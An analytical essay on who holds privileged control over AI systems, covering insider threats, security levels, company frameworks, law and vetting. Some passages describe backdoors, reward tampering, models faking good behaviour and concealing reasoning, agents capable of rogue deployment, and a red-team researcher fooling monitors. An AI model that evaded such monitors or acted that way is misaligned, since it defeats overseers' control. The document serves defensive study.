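# Choosing and limiting the people and AI agents who control safety-critical AI systems

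## What privileged control is and who can hold it

Privileged control is the power to change the training, evaluation or deployment of an AI system in ways that ordinary staff and users cannot. During training, computers adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model, called its weights, until the model does well on material and tasks that staff have chosen. Staff then evaluate the model by testing what it can do and how it behaves. Somebody then decides whether to deploy it, which may mean selling it to the public or only using it inside the company. Some engineers, executives and contractors hold privileged control, and occasionally an intern does. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools and credentials, can hold it too.

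Much of this power matters before the public has heard of a model. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often starts well before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) reports six months of internal use for OpenAI's GPT-4. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. During that time, nearly all the users are the company's own people and agents, and outsiders see little of what they do.

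### The controls, and the harm one holder could do

An insider is a person or AI agent whose access the organisation authorised. The damage an insider could do depends on which control they hold. The most basic control is the power to start or alter a training run, the long computation that produces the weights. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, alleging that the intern had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because they were unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance also said the tampering did not affect its official projects. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, treats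 the episode as a sign that even junior insiders could do substantial harm, but acknowledges that little information about it is available.

Secretly tampering with a model would be worse than destroying it. Stix and colleagues imagine a rogue employee who alters training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. If each model helps to train the next, later models could inherit the backdoor, leaving a series of models loyal to one person. They cite no recorded case of this.

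Setting the reward, the score that marks a model's behaviour as good or bad during training, is a less visible power. Training moves the model towards whatever scores well, so someone who changes the scoring can teach it to cut corners or favour a particular company without writing down an instruction to do so. Delaney and colleagues include poisoned practice tasks and corrupted AI graders among the ways to sabotage training, and they warn that such changes may compound over time and escape notice. Honest mistakes in designing these tasks can also reward bad behaviour, as Stix and colleagues point out, so a saboteur could claim that a deliberate change was a mistake.

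Being able to read or copy the weights is a different kind of control, because anyone who copies them has the model and can train its safety measures away. A company can retrain a spoiled model or restore an altered setting, but it cannot recall a copied file. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. Many staff need to run a model to do their jobs, but far fewer need access to the weights.

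A person who controls an evaluation or its pass mark can make a dangerous model look safe without changing the model. Companies test for abilities such as helping to build biological weapons, and they set the result at which stronger safeguards apply. That person could drop the hardest questions or move the pass mark. Stix and colleagues recommend that test results also determine which employees may use a new model. Under that scheme, a false pass would also loosen access inside the company.

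Editing a live system prompt, the text that a company places ahead of every user's request to set the model's role, takes effect almost at once and needs no training. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa with users who had asked about something else. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised change and admitted that someone had got round its review process for prompts. Users noticed because the replies were so far off topic. An edit that tilted only relevant answers, or that directed the model to serve the editor's own interests (an example from Stix and colleagues), might have lasted much longer.

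Safety filters keep a public model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Researchers inside AI companies often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, because they need to see what the underlying model can do. A person who can switch off the filters or obtain such a version has a stronger tool for wrongdoing than any customer could buy. Delaney and colleagues list biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks as the most extreme things people inside a company might attempt with it.

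Whoever approves a release need not work on the model, but approving it exposes the public to any problems that others missed or hid. Halting a release that has gone wrong also takes authority, and public documents are vague about who has it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic AI developer, reconstructed from companies' safety policies, legislation and similar material. In that reconstruction, a named party has authority to widen a model's deployment, but no named party has authority to narrow it. This finding concerns only the published record, and companies may well have someone with that authority without saying so.

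### Who gets access

Stix and colleagues use the phrase "privileged access" for the ability and permission to use a model before its external release, which is narrower than privileged control. In the arrangements they describe, access may go to the whole company, including contractors; to teams selected for expertise, seniority or security clearance; to a handful of leaders; or to the chief executive alone. AI systems may also be users in their own right, and conceivably the only ones.

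Stix and colleagues think that restricting access to a model does not necessarily make a company safer. Limiting it to a few teams reduces unchecked use, but it also leaves fewer people able to see what those teams are doing. If only the leadership knows about the model, almost no one else can observe how it is used. They acknowledge that their account is largely conjecture, since companies disclose little about internal use. Still, the problem seems real, and it is a reason to reject policies that aim only to shorten the access list.

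Access to a model also comes in degrees. Stix and colleagues distinguish permission to read (code, data, the company's security arrangements), permission to write (new code, new datasets) and permission to execute (put changes into effect). An agent that reviews training code needs only permission to read it. If it can also merge its own corrections into the codebase, it can influence the training run.

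### Admission, permission and checking

A company that grants privileged control makes three decisions that people often confuse: whom to admit to a role, what the role may do, and how to check its use. In the ByteDance case, hiring the intern may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Whether an intern's account should have been able to alter training code is a question of permission, and whether anyone compared the code before and after each change is a question of checking. At xAI, someone evaded an existing check, and the company promised more checks. The news reports on the two cases do not cover how either company selected the person, so we cannot tell from either case whether better selection would have helped.

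Permission may be the decision with the least obvious owner. Carlucci and colleagues found plenty of public detail about the mechanisms that enforce limits, such as access controls and lists of permitted commands, but no named party who writes the policy behind them. Reviewers then look at changes one at a time, and many small permissions can add up to a total that no one has approved.

Admission can be rule-based or discretionary. Rule-based selection means choosing by criteria fixed in advance and applied alike to every candidate. In a driving test, for example, everyone who meets the standard gets a licence, whatever the examiner thinks of them personally. Discretionary selection means choosing by the judgement of a manager or committee, as when a restaurant owner watches several cooks work for an evening and hires the one she trusts. If she instead hires a nephew who cannot cook, she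 makes an insider-favouring appointment, which means giving someone a post or access because of a tie to the chooser, at the expense of fitness for it. ("Insider" here refers to the tie, and the nephew had no authorised access beforehand.) Discretion allows favouritism but does not always involve it, since the owner may have seen a quality in one cook that no written test would catch.

The usual principle for permissions is least privilege, which means giving each person or agent only the access its current task needs. A hotel key card, for example, opens only the guest's own room and stops working at checkout. Separation of duties divides a sensitive action so that no one person or agent can complete it alone, as in an office where the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also pay it. Two-person approval is a form of this in which a second authorised party must approve the action.

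### Means, motive and opportunity

Detective fiction supplies a handy way to sort all these safeguards. Delaney and colleagues build their framework for reporting on internal model use around means, motive and opportunity, and they apply the scheme to employees and AI models alike. Means covers the ability to do the harm, including the ability to do it covertly. Motive is the inclination to do it. Opportunity is the chance to do it undetected, given the access limits and monitoring in place. A company would report evidence of roughly this kind:

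| | Staff and contractors | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Means | How much more dangerous help an internal model gives than public ones; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff | Scores on software, research and hacking tests; ability to conceal reasoning |
| Motive | Background checks for high-risk roles; records of security violations; numbers of people flagged | Behaviour in staged situations that appear unmonitored; cases of gaming the reward; misbehaviour in real use |
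| Opportunity | Numbers of people at each level of access; logging; approval by several people for sensitive operations | Permissions; human review of the model's code; attempts to defeat the monitoring |

Vetting, which means checking a person's background and conduct before and during privileged access, addresses motive, while access limits address opportunity. The distinction is useful because the two fail in different ways. A skilled foreign agent can pass vetting, and tests of a model's inclinations can mislead because models sometimes fake good behaviour. Access limits don't depend on judging anyone's character, but they can have holes that nobody has looked for, so Delaney and colleagues want companies to attack their own controls regularly. They have the least trust in arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm, because models keep improving. In the long run, they expect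 motive to matter most for AI models, because a very capable model with wide access will already have the means and the opportunity.

The scheme leaves out carelessness, because Delaney and colleagues consider only intentional or goal-directed harm. Official American definitions of insider risk are wider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI models can be insiders too, notes that these definitions cover harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". A tired engineer who deletes the wrong dataset has no motive for vetting to find, but least privilege still limits the damage. That is a fairly strong reason not to treat good vetting as a substitute for tight access.

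METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applied the three headings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR assessed whether the companies' internal agents had the ability, the inclination and the chance to launch a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust, and it expected that limit to weaken within months. The exercise fell short of an audit because the companies could redact information and could withdraw silently before approving any disclosure.

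METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR inferred that current models would find this very hard to do, because the company can read their reasoning. The result is less reassuring about human insiders, who plan in private.

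### An invented developer

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic company because too little information is public about any real one. For the same reason, this section uses a hypothetical developer, Tarnside, with 2,000 staff and 5,000 AI agents. Six roles there carry privileged control, and for simplicity nobody holds more than one. The figures are made up.

| Role at Tarnside | People | Agents | What the role can do |
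|---|---|---|---|
| Training operator | 40 | 200 | Start or alter a training run |
| Reward designer | 25 | 60 | Set the reward and the practice tasks |
| Weights custodian | 12 | 0 | Read or copy the model weights |
| Evaluator | 30 | 100 | Change tests and pass marks |
| Deployment engineer | 48 | 40 | Edit the live system prompt; switch safety filters off |
| Release approver | 5 | 0 | Approve release |
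| Total | 160 | 400 | |

Eight percent of the staff hold privileged control, as do a larger number of agents. No agent can approve a release, but agents may well write the summary that the five approvers read. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report AI involvement in release decisions largely for this reason. The deployment engineer's role looks too broad. Someone who edits prompts all day doesn't seem to need the ability to switch off filters, so applying the principle of least privilege would mean splitting the job.

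The risk of misuse also depends on how many people hold access. *AI Security Priorities* cites RAND, an American research institute, which advises cutting the number of people with access to sensitive systems. Suppose that each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misuse in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* holders and a chance *p* for each, the probability of at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is about 86% a year if all 2,000 employees can copy the weights, about 15% for 160 people, and 1.2% for the 12 custodians. Vetting lowers *p* and access limits lower *n*. When the total risk is small, halving either one roughly halves that risk.

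The assumption of independence is doubtful. If all five approvers owe their jobs to the same chief executive, they may all sign when asked, and a second signature would add little. The 400 agents are even less independent if they run on one model, because every agent then has that model's faults, including any agent that Tarnside has assigned to check another's work.

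## What AI developers and governments publish about staff access

American and European law does not require the people who hold privileged control of AI systems to be licensed, as airline pilots are. Developers decide who gets this access and what each person may do with it, and they publish some of these decisions in safety frameworks. RAND has written security benchmarks that developers can measure themselves against, and European and Californian rules call for certain precautions and disclosures. For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government also imposed a selection rule based on nationality.

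### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and describes the security a company would need against each. The security levels range from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Level 3 covers insiders and organised criminals. The advice on insiders includes reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights and running an insider-threat programme, in which a team looks for warning signs among staff and trains colleagues to report them.

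Most people who use a model never need to read the whole file of weights, so RAND includes copy-resistant interfaces among the measures for level 3. A researcher sends a request through the interface, and the system runs the model and returns only the result. A company can also watch for transfers large enough to contain the weights, which run to terabytes for a leading model.

RAND drew its benchmarks mainly from interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialized in insider threats. Its ratings of each attack's feasibility are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The levels give companies and governments a common vocabulary, but they are weak evidence about which personnel measures work.

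*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scheme to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, which guarding a model's weights does not protect. According to the paper, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen technique could save a rival years of work. A valuable technique may fit in a few sentences. Researchers keep these techniques in code, documents, chat messages and their own memories, and can reveal them over dinner or in a conference talk. The experts consulted for the study rated human spying, and weaknesses in a company's personnel and procedures, as highly feasible routes for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs.

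Two-person approval can protect a file, but no company can require a second signature before a researcher talks to a friend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know the whole of it. The demands on staff rise steeply with the level:

| Level | Attackers | Main demands for protecting algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
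| 1 and 2 | Amateurs; opportunistic professionals | Ordinary good security practice, with little burden on staff |
| 3 | Organised criminals; insiders | Formal classification of information; an insider-threat programme |
| 4 and 5 | Leading state operations | Isolated facilities for each compartment; vetting to government standards; limits on researchers' travel and communication |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers could probably start on the first three levels now, but that the top two would change how a company works from day to day and might need government help. They do not recommend a particular level, and accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic insights.

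Compartments also create a safety risk, because a researcher who cannot see a neighbouring project cannot notice that someone has tampered with it. Stix and colleagues raised the same worry about short access lists. A company could reduce that risk by letting a few reviewers see every compartment, but those reviewers would then know more than anyone else and would need the closest vetting.

### What the companies commit to

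The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on RAND's levels. It recommends stronger security for models that could automate AI research than for models that could help with most other dangerous tasks. Outsiders can therefore ask whether the company meets a specific standard, but the framework does not state whether it does or how many staff can access the weights.

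OpenAI has published two documents that list measures for staff. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its security controls apply to models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company released in May 2026, explains how it meets new legal requirements. The two differ in what they cover:

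| | *Preparedness Framework* (security controls) | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Not listed | OpenAI screens employees and contractors |
| Number of people with access | Strictly limited; no figure | Authorised personnel only; no figure |
| Two-person approval | For changes to critical infrastructure; possibly for access | An example of the controls on unreleased weights |
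| Logging | OpenAI logs and reviews access | Detailed logs are an example of the controls on weights |

The *Preparedness Framework* also commits OpenAI to least privilege, separation of duties, and regular audits of who has access. These are the right principles, but the wording is vague. "Screened" could mean a passport check or a month-long investigation of the candidate's finances and foreign contacts. OpenAI mentions multi-party approval only as an example of a control, so a reader cannot tell which operations need a second person's approval.

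Tarnside, the invented developer, could truthfully publish the same sentences whether 12 people or 160 could copy its weights. By the earlier calculation, the annual risk of serious misuse would be more than ten times higher with 160. The sentences omit the number of people with this access, which matters more than most of the measures that companies describe.

Companies have some reason to keep details private. RAND accepts that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share, and a list of the people with access to the weights would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report only the number of people with access, which would reveal much less, because an attacker would probably gain little from learning that it was 12 or 160.

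OpenAI uses outside security auditors, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* cites SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, two standard checks on a company's information security. These give customers some assurance that an auditor has examined the controls, but the public cannot learn from them how thoroughly OpenAI vets people or whether it authorises too many.

The commitments may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the most severe thresholds. Much of the existing text dates from 2023, when those thresholds were hypothetical.

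### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) set the security required for models above certain danger thresholds. Under version 2.2 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the standard was meant to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees, but not against "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic added that exclusion to a footnote in May 2025, about a week before it first applied the standard to a model. The previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

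The definition of a "sophisticated insider" included anyone with standing access to systems that process model weights and anyone who could request temporary access, regardless of skill. At Tarnside, the 12 weights custodians would qualify, and the 40 training operators probably would too, since a training run processes the weights. The standard would therefore cover theft by staff with neither kind of access, such as a receptionist, but not by the people best placed to take the model.

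There is a reasonable case for excluding people whose job is to handle the weights from the standard. They are among the hardest attackers to stop, and admitting this is better than claiming to have solved the problem. They are still subject to controls. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3, it announced that access to weights would need authorisation from two parties. But the company has not publicly claimed that this control would stop a determined attempt by one of them, or by two working together.

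A second dispute concerned people outside Anthropic, at the cloud providers whose machines run its models. An essay from late 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that model weights can be no safer than the provider that hosts them. Anthropic had committed to resisting corporate espionage teams. The essay argued that this must include a team at a cloud company with physical control of the machines, and expressed doubt that Anthropic could stop one.

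Whether Anthropic was breaking its commitment depends on who counts as an insider. If cloud executives who can reach the machines are sophisticated insiders, the standard does not cover them, so Anthropic has not promised to be able to stop them. If the term includes only people with authorised access to the weights, the standard covers most cloud staff and Anthropic must be able to stop them. A member of Anthropic's staff, giving a personal impression, took the narrower reading and thought the company met the standard, but could not explain why the policy referred to access to systems. The critic thought that the definition Anthropic seemed to be using would include 2,000 to 3,000 people, and that most readers would have expected 50 to 100.

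The technical evidence is also contested. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no operator, however senior, can read a customer's data, and that the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections. The NCC Group review is good evidence that the weights are safe from a curious technician acting alone, but much weaker evidence that they would be safe from a provider whose executives had decided to take them. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the company has kept its word when one reading of a definition exempts at least twenty times as many people as another.

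Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old version tied specific safeguards to each level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place. The July 2026 version relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains the company's security plans, and on Risk Reports, with provision for external review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one. That objection may be too harsh where outside reviewers see the evidence. For staff access, though, a fixed requirement is much easier to check than an argument, because a reviewer only needs to find out whether the company has met it.

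### What the law adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives the most concrete list of measures against insider threats. Signatories agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to read or change unreleased weights. They also agree to train staff to recognise insider threats, to confine models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and to check training data for tampering. These measures are aimed at AI models as well as people, since a model might copy itself out of the company or sabotage its work. Under separate provisions, signatories agree to limit the number of people with less protected access to the weights and to review authorisations at least every six months.

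Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with duties under the EU's AI Act. The powers to enforce those duties date from August 2026 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*). OpenAI calls its *Frontier Governance Framework* the public summary of the safety document it keeps under the Code. A European regulator may therefore be able to find out what "screened" means, but other readers can't check.

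California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law does not require background checks or limit how many people have access. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, also relies heavily on mandatory disclosure.

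A disclosure law suits a field where nobody yet knows the best controls, because companies can change their methods without waiting for the legislature. But California can penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives the developer's lawyers good reason to keep its promises vague. A law that required a few standard figures, such as the number of people who can copy the model's weights, would leave less room for vagueness.

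### Nationality as a selection rule

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that this included foreign persons inside the United States, because American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations.

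Staff do not seem to have been the main target, since Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. But according to Just Security, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, and dropped the idea after the industry objected. The resolution in June covered only the two models, so the government could issue a similar letter about another model.

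A nationality rule for access is fixed in advance, and a manager cannot waive it for a friend. It is also quick to apply to employees, because the company already holds their papers. A hostile state may have more leverage over its own citizens, particularly those with family at home, and Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile actor a real advantage if its safeguards failed. If the government learned of an urgent danger and had no time to examine individuals, a temporary nationality rule might be defensible.

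The June rule looks poor as a standing policy because, even when applied impartially, it screened people by nationality rather than by security risk. It treated a Canadian who had worked at Anthropic for years the same way as a new arrival with ties to a foreign intelligence service, and it did nothing about an American with gambling debts.

A ban on foreign nationals would also shut out a large part of the workforce, though critics sometimes overstate how large. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban would lock out most of the engineers. But many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign persons. Just Security cites an estimate of roughly 70% for leading AI researchers in the United States, but that includes people who were only educated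 abroad. Neither figure shows how many employees the June letter affected. Recruitment could still suffer seriously, because researchers choosing between countries will consider the chance of suddenly losing access to their own work.

### Vetting people one at a time

A week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which took a different approach. It directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, a period that ended in early October. The partnerships may include help with vetting personnel. Companies do not have to accept this help, and the memorandum sets no standard for who should pass the vetting.

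Government help with vetting would be useful because an intelligence agency may know things that a company's ordinary background check would never reveal, such as that a candidate's business partner works for a foreign spy service. Under a Californian law on investigative reports, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. A witness from the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that if the government did the checking, it could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation.

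The same arrangement would make mistakes hard to correct. An engineer who loses a post because of a one-line recommendation cannot dispute evidence that neither they nor their employer has seen. Companies might also hesitate to let a powerful customer influence their hiring. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contractual limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that officials would use vetting to pressure companies, but a company in a dispute with the government would have reason to worry that they might.

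Just Security proposes a graded system built on the technology control plans that defence contractors already use. Such a plan records who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The checks would deepen with the damage that a person could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for help with weapons or hacking, would also face a review of their foreign contacts.
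- The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, under criteria adapted from those for government security clearances.

The review of contacts follows US arms export rules, which do not treat nationality alone as a bar. Those rules let an organisation screen an employee for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. Just Security also recommends that companies log staff prompts to internal models and the outputs, since a model can produce sensitive information that no stored file contains.

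I think this proposal is better than a nationality ban because it takes conduct into account and concentrates effort on the people who could do the most harm.

At Tarnside, the strictest checks would apply to the 12 weights custodians and 48 deployment engineers, or 3% of the staff. The middle tier is harder to keep small, because if every employee can query a new model during internal deployment, nearly everyone needs a review of their foreign contacts. A company would have to restrict internal use first or run a very large vetting programme.

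Chinese nationals would remain a hard case because the arms rules include a policy of denying licences for them. Just Security therefore expects companies to keep these employees away from certain weapons tests altogether. Reviews of foreign contacts also burden immigrants most, since they have relatives and former colleagues abroad. These reviews are aimed at espionage and can miss other motives. The ByteDance intern, for example, allegedly acted out of resentment over computing resources, which a list of foreign contacts would not have revealed.

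### What staff could see at OpenAI

Reporting on OpenAI allows a rare comparison of a company's published principles with its practice. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided sensitive projects into compartments, so that staff could discuss them only with colleagues who had been admitted. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), which The Indian Express also carried, describes security at the company as less orderly. Reuters published it in November, weeks after prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in a conference room.

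Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was stored on the code-sharing service GitHub and the messaging service Slack. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

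OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository doesn't contain its models' weights or critical details about them. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five sources confirmed the restrictions.

The two accounts are largely compatible. A company can tightly restrict access to its weights while leaving much of its know-how open to its engineers. The same distinction between weights and know-how separates RAND's first report from its second. The sources are anonymous and some of what they describe is in the past, so the report cannot establish how wide access is today. But if their account of the repository is right, OpenAI's practice fell well short of the *Preparedness Framework*, under which access should depend on a person's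 job and need to know.

Wide access is dangerous even when every employee is loyal, because an outsider who takes over an account can see whatever its owner could. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the main repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

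Open access also has benefits for research, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas. According to Reuters' sources, some employees who raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI disputes that it neglected the problem, and one source said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. In November the company also announced that an outside firm, Cathedral, would help test its defences.

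OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will independently evaluate, from within the company, its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. It does not list staff vetting or the number of people with access to the weights among the subjects to be evaluated.

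## What theory says about rules, discretion and shared control

A background check can rule out a candidate, but it rarely shows which of two acceptable candidates to choose. AI developers publish very little about how they make that choice. Economists and political scientists have modelled it in other organisations, and computer scientists have studied for fifty years how much any one person should be able to do. Their models contain no data on AI companies, so they mainly help identify which facts about a company would matter.

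### A test against a manager

Suppose Tarnside has one opening for a weights custodian and two vetted candidates. The company can give them a standard test or leave the choice to a manager who has worked with both. The manager may remember which of them admitted a mistake last spring, but she may also favour an ally.

Say that the test picks the better candidate 70% of the time. The manager does so 80% of the time when neither candidate is a favourite of hers, but only 50% of the time when one is. If a favourite is in the running in a share *f* of cases, her overall score is

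0.8(1 − *f*) + 0.5*f* = 0.8 − 0.3*f*

She does better than the test only when *f* is below one third. She scores 74% when a fifth of cases involve favourites and 65% when half do.

These figures are invented, but the method works for any others. If the manager is right with probability *m* in ordinary cases and *b* when a favourite is in the running, and the test is right with probability *t*, discretion wins when *f* is below (*m* − *t*)/(*m* − *b*). The threshold moves a good deal with small changes:

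| Assumption | Discretion wins when *f* is below |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 33% |
| A better test, right 75% of the time | 17% |
| Milder favouritism: the manager is right 60% of the time with a favourite present | 50% |
| Favourites are usually the weaker candidate: she is right 30% of the time | 20% |

She would score 50% by always picking the favourite if favourites were, on average, no better or worse than their rivals. That assumption may be unfair to some managers, whose allies became allies because they were good at the work.

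Tarnside could also let the manager choose in ordinary cases and use the test whenever she has a tie to a candidate. This scores 0.8 − 0.1*f*, which is better than the test alone unless every case involves a favourite. However, ties are hard to discover. If she discloses only half of them, the arrangement beats the test only when *f* is below one half.

The model treats *f* as fixed, although staff who know that the manager decides have a reason to win her favor. The test's accuracy can also fall once candidates learn its contents, and a foreign intelligence service could coach its own applicant. The model also counts every wrong choice equally, whether the company ends up with a slightly weaker engineer or a thief. Finding one spy among thousands of honest applicants is a different problem, because the result depends mostly on how rare spies are.

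### Favouritism when access is a reward

How far a supervisor distorts her judgement of a worker depends partly on how the firm uses it. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, model a supervisor who observes a worker's performance and reports on it, while the firm gets its own imperfect reading. The worker's pay depends on both the report and the reading. The supervisor cares about her own pay and, to a degree η (eta), about the worker's, where η is positive for a favourite and negative for someone she dislikes. The firm fines her according to the gap between her report and its own reading, at a rate λ (lambda).

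If each extra point in her report raises the worker's pay by *s*, exaggerating by an amount *b* is worth η*sb* to her and adds ½λ*b*² to the fine she expects. She does best by choosing

*b* = η*s*/λ

So she exaggerates twice as much when her report counts for twice as much.

Favouritism gives firms a reason to adopt rules that look wasteful. Once a supervisor has submitted her report, the firm would do best to weigh her opinion by its accuracy. But if she expects that, she has more reason to distort it. When favouritism does more harm than good, the firm commits in advance to giving her opinion too little weight and giving too much to things she cannot distort, such as seniority. Prendergast and Topel mention an economics department that gave tenure to junior staff with six refereed articles, one of them in a top-five journal, and paid little attention to senior colleagues' opinions of the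 research. The department allegedly adopted the rule in response to earlier favouritism.

In the model, reassigning a worker does not affect the worker's pay, so the firm can use the supervisor's information about assignments without discounting it. Prendergast and Topel accept that real assignments do affect workers' welfare. Assignments at an AI developer surely would, because access to an unreleased model probably brings status and may help someone get their next job. A manager who grants access is therefore granting a reward. Tarnside could shrink that reward by paying weights custodians no more than their peers and treating the post as a chore that people rotate through. The manager's recommendations should then become more honest, even if she still likes the same people.

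Prendergast and Topel also conclude, more surprisingly, that favouritism can benefit a firm. Supervisors enjoy having power over subordinates, so they will accept lower pay to have it, while workers demand extra pay to tolerate arbitrary treatment. If the firm can reduce supervisors' pay by the right amount, its best policy may be to give them more authority. But this result requires that everyone the favouritism harms is compensated. People outside Tarnside who suffer a cyberattack from a stolen model never agreed to such a bargain, so the argument gives little support to tolerating favouritism in decisions about privileged control.

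Fining the supervisor also gives her a reason to shift every report towards what she thinks the firm already believes, since this reduces her expected fine. In an earlier version of the paper, Prendergast and Topel (1993) warned that monitoring supervisors can create "yes men". If Tarnside's executives judged managers by how closely their ratings matched the executives' own, managers would learn to recommend people the executives already liked. It would be better to compare managers' ratings with a record that no executive controls, such as how often a candidate caught errors planted in a training exercise.

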